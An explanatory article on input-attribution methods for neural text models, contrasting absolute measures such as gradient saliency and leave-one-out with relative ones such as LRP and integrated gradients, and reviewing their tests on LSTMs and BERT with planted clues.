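# Absolute and relative measures of input influence in neural sequence models

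## What an input-influence score measures

Input attribution assigns each part of a neural network's input a score for its influence on a particular output. When the input is text, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a classifier judges a film review positive, for example, an attribution method might give "wonderful" a score of 0.8 and "the" a score of 0.02. Researchers use these scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence or on accidental patterns in its training data, and to trace a generated answer back to the words that prompted it.

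Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they do not all measure the same quantity, even though their results look much the same (a row of numbers, or a sentence with some words shaded darker than others). Some methods score each token on its own. Others divide a total among the tokens, so a higher score for one token leaves less for the rest. A reader who mistakes one kind of score for the other can get the order of importance backwards.

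### From tokens to scores

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that represents it. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In models of the GPT family, as *Backward Lens* (2024) describes, a matrix then turns the last layer's output into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A sentiment classifier ends the same way, with one logit per class. In the formulas that follow, f(x) is the logit under study, given the input x.

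One way to score a token uses the derivatives of f with respect to the numbers in its embedding. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes very slightly, and together they form the token's gradient. Gradient saliency scores the token by the size of its gradient, which *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) measures as the sum of the squared derivatives. A variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the corresponding embedding number and adds the products, so the score can be negative. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models while they run, still uses these derivatives as one of its ways to find influential tokens.

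Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, is cruder. Run the network on the full text, run it again without one token, and subtract:

leave-one-out score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

"Without" usually means that a vector of zeros replaces the token's embedding. An input used this way to represent the absence of information is called a baseline. Arras and colleagues also use a version that subtracts probabilities instead of logits. The choice matters because a probability also changes when the logit of a rival class changes. The method is slow because it needs one extra run of the network for every token, whereas a gradient needs one forward and one backward run for the whole text.

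Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also compute attention weights as they run. Each layer contains attention heads, and at each position in the text, a head mixes vectors from the positions available to it. The attention weights are the proportions in which it mixes them. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) gives the standard formula, in which a softmax keeps every weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one position add up to 1.

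### Two questions about influence

An absolute measure scores how much the output would change if a given token changed. Each token's score is computed without using the other tokens' scores, and the scores of a text need not add up to a fixed total. In a ten-token sentence, every token can score high, or none can. A token's score can still depend on its context. For example, the derivative for "good" may well depend on whether "not" precedes it.

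A relative measure estimates what part of the output is due to each token. The parts add up to a fixed total, so a larger part for one token leaves less for the others. Gradient saliency and leave-one-out are absolute measures, which score each token without dividing a total. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is relative because it passes the output score back through the network in shares until it reaches the inputs. Integrated gradients, which accumulates derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input, is also relative. Attention weights are relative too, but the total they divide is always 1, whatever the output score.

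The contrast is older than today's language models. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that detects cars in photographs. Squared derivatives address "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a division of the output addresses "what makes this image a car?" An earlier paper, *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), phrases the second question as why the function reached a certain value and not zero. Part of an output can be "due to" a token only in comparison with some other state, so methods that divide a total need a reference state, whether chosen explicitly or set by default.

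### Where the two answers disagree: an investment

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with no neural network in it. A linear model predicts a person's capital C in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000

The derivatives are 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much capital as an extra dollar in the first, so the derivatives rank x₂ first. The contributions are 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, out of a final capital of $115,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the second contribution as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The contributions rank x₁ first, with about 91% of the capital. Both rankings are correct, but derivatives are useful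 for deciding where to invest another dollar, while contributions show where the final capital came from.

Ancona and colleagues use the example to separate local from global attribution. A local attribution describes how the output changes under infinitesimal changes to the actual input. A global attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline, which in the example is an investment of zero. For gradient saliency and integrated gradients, "local" corresponds to "absolute" and "global" to "relative", but this may not hold for other methods.

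The local–global distinction concerns the size of the change considered, while the absolute–relative distinction concerns whether the scores are shares of a total, so a measure can be both global and absolute. Leave-one-out is an example. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the capital from $115,000 to $10,000, a drop of $105,000. Ancona and colleagues count leave-one-out as global because it compares the output with a baseline far from the actual input. It is still absolute because nothing in the procedure makes the drops add up to the capital; they do so here only because the model is linear. Gradient × input is also global in their scheme, and it counts as absolute here because its scores add up to the output only for certain models. Attention weights are relative because they are shares, but they are neither local nor global because they involve neither a derivative nor a baseline.

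### Two words: both needed, or either enough

In a linear model, each input contributes to the output independently of the others. The words in a text usually interact, and two small functions show what happens when they do. Both functions take a text of two words, each present (1) or absent (0).

In the first function, f = x₁·x₂, both words are needed. For example, "Nobel" and "Peace" together predict "Prize" as the next word, but neither does so alone. In the second, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, either word is enough. For example, a review that contains "superb" and "wonderful" would count as positive with just one of them. Both functions equal 1 when both words are present.

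When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the derivative of x₁·x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 1, and the derivative of the second function, x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, is 1 − x₂ = 0. Leave-one-out gives the same scores, because removing either word changes the first function from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1. Dividing the total equally gives each word a score of 1/2 for both functions.

| Score of (word 1, word 2) when both are present | Both needed | Either suffices |
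|---|---|---|
| Derivative | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Equal division of the output | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The absolute scores don't show that the second function depends on its words. "Superb" and "wonderful" both score zero, just like a word the model ignores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, make this objection to leave-one-out: if two inputs play an identical and critical role but only one is necessary, both score zero. When both words are needed, the absolute scores are too high as a measure of credit. They add up to 2 for an output of 1 because each word gets full credit for a shared effect.

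The equal division also hides what an edit to the text would do. Its two columns are identical, so the halves don't show whether removing one word would destroy the prediction or leave it untouched.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, gives each of two words the same share whether both are needed or either suffices. It adds the words one at a time, credits each with the change it brings, and averages over every order. The second word added gets all the credit when both are needed, and the first gets it when either suffices. Each word comes first in half the orders, so its average is a half in both cases. With two words, the share is the mean of two experiments: removing the word from the full text and adding it to an empty one. The results are 1 and 0 when both words are needed and 0 and 1 when either suffices, so averaging removes the difference.

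Researchers who study the internals of language models run those two experiments separately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a technique that replaces some of a network's internal values with values saved from a run on another prompt. Corrupting one part in an intact run shows whether that part is necessary, and it finds both inputs of an AND arrangement but neither input of an OR. Restoring one part in a corrupted run shows whether that part is sufficient, and it finds both inputs of an OR but neither input of an AND. OR arrangements occur in real transformers as backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers disable another one. The takeover is usually partial. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so removal still showed the remaining 30%. Redundancy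 in a trained network may therefore reduce an absolute score more often than it eliminates it. A search for the smallest set of parts that preserves a model's behaviour can still miss the backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that such a set needs every connection of an AND gate but only one from each OR gate.

The halves also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that for x₁·x₂, integrated gradients gives (½, ½) against a baseline of (0, 0) but (0, 1) against (1, 0), where the first word is already present. With the second baseline, the first word's share is zero, yet removing the word would lower the output from 1 to 0. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove more generally that, for a broad class of relative measures that includes integrated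 gradients, a zero score does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive score does not imply that more of the feature would raise the output.

### What the scores add up to

The methods differ in whether their scores sum to a quantity that can be identified before the scores are computed. The totals for the first four methods in the table below come from Arras and colleagues, and the other two follow from the methods' definitions.

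| Method | Score of one token | Sum over all tokens | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (squared) | Squared length of the token's gradient | Squared length of the whole gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖² | Absolute |
| Gradient × input | Token's gradient times its embedding, summed | Dot product of the gradient with the input, ∇f(x)·x | Absolute |
| Leave-one-out | f(x) − f(x without the token) | No fixed total | Absolute |
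| LRP | Share of the output passed back to the token | The output, f(x) | Relative |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives accumulated from baseline to input | f(x) − f(baseline) | Relative |
| Attention weights (one head, one position) | Proportion of the head's mix | 1 | Relative |

The scores in the first row divide up the function's steepness at this input, as measured by the squared gradient norm, rather than its output. If one token's gradient grows, the total grows with it and the other scores stay the same.

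Gradient × input scores do not always add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues show that they do so exactly in networks whose output doubles when the input doubles, such as those built from rectified linear units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero) without added constants. In other networks, the sum can be far from the output. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives the example f = x₁ + I, where I is the interaction x₁·x₂². Gradient × input gives x₁ + I to the first input and 2I to the second, for a total of x₁ + 3I. The interaction is counted three times because it is a product of three factors, and each factor contributes a derivative. For the same reason, the scores for x₁·x₂ added up to 2 in the two-word example, while those for the investments, which had one factor per term, added up correctly.

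For that function, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x₁ + I/3 and 2I/3, while Shapley values are x₁ + I/2 and I/2. Both pairs sum to the output, so a fixed total does not determine the shares. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) traces the differences among fourteen methods to the proportions in which they distribute the inputs' separate and joint effects. A correct total also does not make the scores useful, since a rule that assigned the entire output to the first token of every text would have one too.

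Two of the totals in the table need qualification. LRP's shares add up to the output, except for what goes to the network's bias terms and to a small number that prevents division by values near zero. Attention weights add up to 1, but this total has no direct connection to the output. It covers only one mixing step, and a large model performs very many. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that a weight also leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, so it doesn't determine how much a token adds even within that step. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a tiny vector can add less than a weight of 0.1 on a long one.

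### Absolute values, percentages and conserved totals

Taking the absolute value of a score drops any minus sign. This is separate from whether a measure is absolute in the sense used here, though the shared word makes the two easy to confuse. Leave-one-out, for example, is an absolute measure and keeps its signs. Suppose "brilliant" scores +3 and "boring" −2 for the positive class. Without signs, the scores become 3 and 2, and "boring" wrongly appears to support the positive class. Losing the signs can matter in practice. Arras and colleagues took sentences that a classifier had got wrong and deleted the lowest-scoring words first, to try to remove the evidence against the correct class. Deletion based on squared gradients did worse than random deletion, because the lowest squared-gradient scores belong to words that hardly matter, and the harmful words are elsewhere in the ranking.

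Dividing by the sum turns any set of positive scores into percentages. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) does this with the lengths of gradients and presents the resulting values, which lie between 0 and 1, as contributions. These values have the form of a relative measure, but they are only as meaningful as the sum used to compute them. In the investment example, the derivatives 1.05 and 10 become 9.5% and 90.5%, which are not shares of the capital, since the first investment supplied 91% of it. The division also discards magnitude, so scores of 0.01 and 0.01 give the same two halves as scores of 5 and 5. In the two-word example, leave-one-out scores of (1, 1) become (½, ½), which happens to match the equal division, while (0, 0) cannot be normalized because the sum is zero.

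A method can also conserve a total by construction, which makes rescaling at the end unnecessary. In LRP, the total is set at the start, and each unit of the network redistributes all the relevance it receives to the units below it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a junction also flows out. The shares of several tokens can be added to give the share of a phrase or a paragraph. However, the shares need not lie between 0 and 1, because some versions of LRP allow negative relevance. One token's share can then exceed the whole output while another's is negative.

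### The deletion test

Because there are many ways to score a token, researchers need to check faithfulness, the degree to which scores reflect what the model used. The most common check is the deletion test. Montavon and colleagues describe it as a loop that records the output, removes the remaining feature with the highest score, and repeats until no features are left. For text, removing a word means setting its embedding to zero. The recorded outputs form a curve, and a smaller area under it means the scores ranked the features that mattered closer to the top. Some researchers also remove the lowest-scoring features first, to test whether negative scores mark evidence against the output.

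Redundant words show why the result of a deletion test is hard to predict from a method's definition. If a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and a dozen filler words, and either adjective alone is enough to produce the output, leave-one-out gives every word a score of zero. The words are then deleted in an arbitrary order, and the output may hold steady until most of them are gone. A method that divides the output among the words ranks the two adjectives highest, so the output collapses at the second deletion. Ancona and colleagues saw something similar with an image of a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 deletions the ranking by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

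"Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks" defines a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the change in output when the whole set is removed. Leave-one-out satisfies it for n = 1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features, because its scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output. None of the methods examined in the paper satisfies it for every n unless the model is linear or behaves as if it were. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word or both changes the output by 1, so each word's score would have to be 1 and the two scores would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible.

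The test is biased toward leave-one-out because both work by removing parts of the input. Arras and colleagues accordingly use a leave-one-out ranking as the 100% mark on their scale. A text with many words removed is also unlike anything in most models' training data, so a drop in the output may reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the loss of evidence.

How much the measures differ in practice depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random sets of features per input, for many set sizes, and correlated each set's summed scores with the actual change in output. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, gradient × input, leave-one-out, LRP and integrated gradients all gave equivalent results, with a correlation near its maximum for almost every set size, because each word contributed more or less independently of its neighbours. On a recurrent network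 for the same task, where internal gates multiply signals together, the methods disagreed.

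## Gradient scores and relevance shares in a recurrent network

Before transformers, many text classifiers were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. From 2015 on, researchers applied a series of attribution methods to LSTMs, in several cases to the same trained model, so the methods can be compared directly.

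At each step t, an LSTM computes a candidate signal g from the current word's embedding and its own previous output h. It also computes three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The new memory c and the new output h are then:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the new signal it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory it passes to the rest of the network. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A full-sized LSTM has many such memory cells, and a classifier computes its logits from their outputs after the last word. Multiplying by gates makes attribution hard because there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product between its factors.

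### Gradient saliency and word removal in sentiment models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, brought gradient saliency from image recognition to sentiment models. They trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled from very negative to very positive. Their saliency score is |∂S/∂e|, the absolute value of the derivative of the class score S with respect to one number e in a word's embedding. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in all three networks, most strongly in the bidirectional LSTM, which combines one LSTM that reads forwards with another that reads backwards.

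Li and colleagues presented the derivative as a measure of how much each input contributes to the decision, but one of their own examples is evidence against this reading. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network without gates had high saliency on the second clause and very little on the first, yet it classified the sentence as very negative. Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network confidently predicted a positive review, so the negative verdict must have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives approximate a highly nonlinear function too roughly. Saturation is one possible cause. If "hate" has already pushed a tanh unit close to −1, a slightly stronger "hate" barely changes the unit's output, so the derivative is close to zero.

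A year later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, objected that saliency assumes a linear model, and they removed words instead. Their leave-one-out score is the signed relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which has a very positive label, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning that removing it reduced the bidirectional LSTM's negative log-likelihood for the correct label by 82%. Negative scores pointed to systematic mistakes, such as treating "enjoying" as positive in "i should be enjoying this". Gradient saliency can't identify such words because it is never negative.

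### The ε-rule

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended LRP to LSTMs and tested the extension on the bidirectional sentiment model that Li and colleagues had released.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) illustrates LRP's proportional shares with a person who has two part-time jobs. Tax depends nonlinearly on total pay, but it seems natural to divide the take-home pay in proportion to each job's pre-tax pay. If the jobs pay $300 and $100 and the person takes home $320, the first job accounts for $240 and the second for $80.

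In a linear layer, unit j adds up the weighted values of the units below it and a constant called the bias: z_j = Σ z_i·w_ij + b_j. The ε-rule passes unit i the following part of unit j's relevance R_j:

R_{i←j} = z_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) × R_j

Each lower unit then adds up the parts it receives from all the units above it. The small number ε, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the denominator away from zero.

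Suppose a unit with relevance 10 receives 6 from one word, −2 from another and 1 from its bias, so that z_j = 5. Ignoring ε, the first word's share of the relevance is 6/5 × 10 = 12, the second word's is −4 and the bias's is 2. The first word's share exceeds 10 because the second word's input is negative. The bias has no units below it to pass its 2 to, so the words end up with 8 of the original 10.

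Arras and colleagues also tried a variant that spreads the bias's share of the relevance evenly over the units below, so that no relevance is lost. In their word-removal tests, this variant did slightly worse than the version that loses some relevance.

### Sharing a product between a gate and a signal

The ε-rule applies to sums, but a gate multiplies a signal. Arras and colleagues proposed assigning all of the product's relevance to the signal. Other researchers divided the relevance in proportion to the two values, as if the network had added them. The table shows these rules and two other variants, with an example in which the gate is 0.9, the signal is −0.8 and the product has a relevance of 1.

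| Rule | Gate's part | Signal's part | Gate and signal in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | R | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | R × gate / (gate + signal) | R × signal / (gate + signal) | 9 and −8 |
| Proportional to absolute values | As above, ignoring signs | As above, ignoring signs | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Equal halves | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve the total. The proportional rule gives extreme shares whenever the gate and the signal nearly cancel when added, even though the network multiplies them. In later sentiment experiments, Arras and colleagues had to raise ε from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable. In the example, an ε of 0.2 would reduce the parts to 3 and −2.67, so two thirds of the relevance would disappear.

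The argument for assigning all the relevance to the signal is that the gate has already affected the size of the product. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the layer above passes little relevance back to it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adds a theoretical argument. A gate never quite reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero. The nearest state with no output therefore has the same gate value and zero signal, and compared with that state, the whole output is due to the signal. This argument is exact only if the signal does not pass through tanh. The rule also depends on a choice of baseline, as the shares from integrated gradients did for x₁·x₂.

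### Signed and unsigned scores for the same sentences

Arras and colleagues used this rule to compare LRP with squared gradients. One very negative review called a film "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". Squared gradients gave "thrilling" a fairly high score for the class "very negative", while LRP gave it a negative score, which marks it as evidence against that class. The sign of a word's LRP score also depended on context. For the same class, "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive before "worth".

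They then ranked every word in the 2,210 test sentences by its squared gradient and by its LRP score for the class "very positive". The squared-gradient ranking runs from words with a strong effect to words with hardly any. Its top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and words such as "into", "that" and "of" ranked lowest. The LRP ranking runs from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Its highest-ranked words included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen", and its lowest included "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame".

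### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Examples like these can't show whether a score is right, because nobody knows exactly how the sentiment model works. In 2019, Arras and colleagues therefore built a task with a known answer. Each step of a sequence has two slots, one of which holds a number. The number is in the first slot at two random steps and in the second slot at all others, and the network must use only the two numbers in the first slot. Some networks learned to add these two numbers, and others to subtract the second from the first.

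Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters. They used sequences of 4 to 10 steps for training and 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps for testing. All the networks they kept were very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so in subtraction the first number should receive relevance equal to its value, the second number relevance equal to minus its value, and the other steps none.

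For a linear function, leave-one-out, gradient × input and dividing the output among the inputs (against a zero baseline) all give these scores, so any disagreement here must come from how the methods handle the network that computes the function. Gradient saliency cannot pass the test, because the derivative of a difference is the same whatever the numbers are. Arras and colleagues left out its results because it did poorly.

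They also included contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs that Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*. It splits each internal state into a part that comes from a chosen word or phrase alone and a remainder, by approximating each gate as a sum of contributions and multiplying out the products. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while the older methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative.

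The table gives the average percentage of the total score, ignoring signs, that fell on the two relevant numbers. The last two columns show how closely the scores followed the numbers in the subtraction task, where the correct correlations are 1 and −1.

| Method | Addition: % on the two numbers | Subtraction: % on the two numbers | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number |
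|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 99.8 | 25.4 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 99.95 | 99.3 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| LRP, absolute values | 18.0 | 15.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| LRP, equal halves | 54.1 | 42.3 | 0.08 | −0.29 |

On subtraction, the proportional rule did no better than a method that spread its scores evenly over 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two numbers. Only gradient × input and the signal-takes-all rule passed both tasks, and one of them is an absolute measure while the other is relative.

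Addition is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. To subtract, the network must use its gates to treat the first number differently from the second. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition failed because its approximation is poor when gates are close to 0 or 1. They say leave-one-out failed because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and behaved erratically when one was missing.

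Missing numbers can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the leave-one-out score fell on the other steps, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The blank itself is probably another cause. Every step in the training sequences had one slot with an absolute value of at least 0.5, so a step with zeros in both slots was also new to the network.

Leave-one-out failed here only as an explanation of where the original answer came from. The network's output did change when Arras and colleagues blanked an irrelevant step, and the method measured that change correctly.

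### Removing words from film reviews

For a test on real text, Arras and colleagues returned to the bidirectional sentiment model, which assigns 46.3% of sentences to the correct one of five classes. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored each word for the correct class. They then removed one, two or three words per sentence and averaged the changes in accuracy. They removed the highest-scoring words first from correctly classified sentences and the lowest-scoring words first from misclassified ones. If the scores rank words well, accuracy should fall in the first group and rise in the second.

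On their scale, random removal scores 0 and leave-one-out based on probabilities scores 100.

| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores removed first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (squared) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Leave-one-out, logits | 96 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
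| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |

Gradient saliency (35) and LRP (97) differ in more than one way, so the gap between them does not by itself show that relative measures are better. Gradient saliency has no sign, which explains the −18 and also hurts its result in the first column, where a high score may belong to a word that is evidence against the class. Gradient × input uses the same derivatives but has a sign and takes the embedding into account, and it scores 66. It is still an absolute measure, so this improvement does not come from dividing a total.

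Testing by word removal favours leave-one-out, so LRP did well to come so close, especially with only one forward and one backward pass per sentence. The fairest comparison is between LRP and the version of leave-one-out that also uses logits. LRP scored 97 and leave-one-out 96 in the first test, and they scored 49 and 50 in the second. On this model, the relative measure and the absolute one found influential words about equally well.

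The choice between logits and probabilities mattered more in the second test, where it made the difference between 50 and 100. This is because removing a word that supports a rival class can be enough to correct a misclassified sentence.

Conservation doesn't explain LRP's success either. All four gate rules conserve relevance apart from what ε absorbs, and three of them did little or no better than random removal. The equal-halves rule shows how relevance can add up to the correct total and still be misallocated. At each step back along the memory, this rule sends half the relevance to the forget gate. After ten steps, less than a thousandth remains on the memory path, and the rest has gone to whatever set the gates.

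LRP also differs from gradient × input here, although some papers had treated them as equivalent. Arras and colleagues note that the two coincide if ε is zero and the network's only nonlinearities are rectified linear units and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). An LSTM doesn't meet the second condition because it has tanh units and gates, and gradient × input also sends derivatives through the gates.

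### A test without deletions

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled whole sentences from different newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time. A classifier then assigned each mixed document to one of 20 topics. An attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a post on the assigned topic.

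On an LSTM, LRP with the signal-takes-all rule hit 79% of the time, blanking single words 60%, gradient × input 59%, and gradient saliency (the length of the gradient) 25%. A random choice hit 22%. The ranking of LRP, gradient × input and gradient saliency therefore doesn't depend on deletion. Blanking single words did much worse than LRP, possibly because a topic usually has redundant clue words. Blanking three words at a time raised the hit rate to 74%.

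The gradient's length can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Poerner and colleagues assume this is why it fails, but it can be only part of the reason, because the same unsigned score reached 79% on the same task with a convolutional network, which detects short phrases and has no gates. On an LSTM that predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural, the score picked out the subject 63% of the time, compared with 27% for a random choice and 86% for LRP.

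### When the gate carries the information

The signal-takes-all rule is based on the assumption that gates regulate information without carrying any. Arras and colleagues found a counterexample. They trained a simplified LSTM, with no forget or output gates, to predict the final reward in a simple game from the agent's moves. The agent collects coins, but only coins picked up after a moneybag earn a reward. The network learned to store the moneybag in memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

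The signal-takes-all rule assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, even though the coins were worthless without it. The proportional and equal-halves rules, which had failed on subtraction, both assigned the moneybag a share. Arras and colleagues also report that the signal-takes-all rule does worse on the arithmetic task when the LSTM has more than one memory cell, perhaps because the gates then store some of the numbers. The 99% result may therefore depend on the network's small size.

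Hand-built networks allow a stricter check, because their designer knows what every unit does. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand. The simplest one adds a fixed amount to its memory for every "a" and subtracts the same amount for every "b". For the input "aabbb", LRP assigns relevance only to the last "b", although removing either "a" would change the output. The memory is back at zero after "aabb", so its proportional share of the relevance is also zero, and the first four letters receive none.

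Hao also built two networks for the harder task of deciding whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. Both networks solve the task perfectly. One keeps counts in its memory, and the other moves between a fixed set of states and rewrites its memory at every letter. Hao removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair remained. On average, this procedure removes 43% of the string with the best possible ranking and 96% with a random one.

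On the counting network, LRP needed 64% and leave-one-out needed 62%. On the state-based network, LRP scored only the last letter and needed 96%, the same as random removal, while leave-one-out needed 53%. Gradient saliency was no better than random removal on the state-based network and slightly worse than random on the counting network.

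## Gradient saliency tested on text with planted clues

The LSTM tests with known answers used tiny or hand-built networks. In a full-sized text classifier, nobody knows beforehand which words the model relies on, and attribution methods often disagree about it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a sentiment classifier. In one film review, the length of the gradient ranked the word "eastwood" highest, gradient × input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in between. A developer who suspected that the model judged films by their actors couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

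Planted clues are more useful for testing saliency than asking people to mark the important words, because a model may rely on different words from a human reader. As Sarpong and Commey point out, a planted clue gives a controlled answer about what the model relies on.

### Planting the clue

Bastings and colleagues started from three real datasets: short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each by 20% with copies of its own texts, into which they inserted invented tokens. The label of these copies depended only on the inserted tokens, in one of three ways:

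- **Single token.** One invented token marks one class, and another marks the other class.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens count only if a further invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the two-token clues, the researchers also scattered single invented tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

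They then checked that the models used the clue. On test texts that all contained it, every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. A faithful method should therefore rank the clue above every other token. The results were very similar when the clue always contradicted the text's original label.

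The planted clues establish only how tokens should rank, so the test can't show whether a token's score is the right size, but it works equally well for absolute and relative measures.

### From a gradient vector to one score

An embedding in the BERT model that Bastings and colleagues used has 768 numbers, so a token's gradient g has 768 derivatives. There are several ways to reduce them to one score:

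length: √(Σ g_k²)

mean: (1/768) · Σ g_k

gradient × input: Σ g_k · e_k, where e is the embedding

The gradient's length is the fastest rate at which the logit can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. Gradient × input is the rate of change when all the numbers in the embedding grow in proportion. The mean reflects what happens when they all rise by the same amount, a direction with no particular meaning. Positive and negative terms can cancel in both the mean and gradient × input. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of 0. Its product with the embedding (2, 2) is also 0, while its product with (2, −1) is 9.

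The table shows the percentage of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the clue, averaged over the three datasets. Bastings and colleagues looked at the top token for single-token clues and at the top two for the others. LIME, which they also tested, masks random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
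|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient, mean | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

The placeholder baseline replaces each word with the model's token for a hidden or unknown word. A random ranking would find 3 to 6%.

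Gradient length was the best method for BERT but the second worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. The weak result on the LSTM agrees with the earlier tests on recurrent networks.

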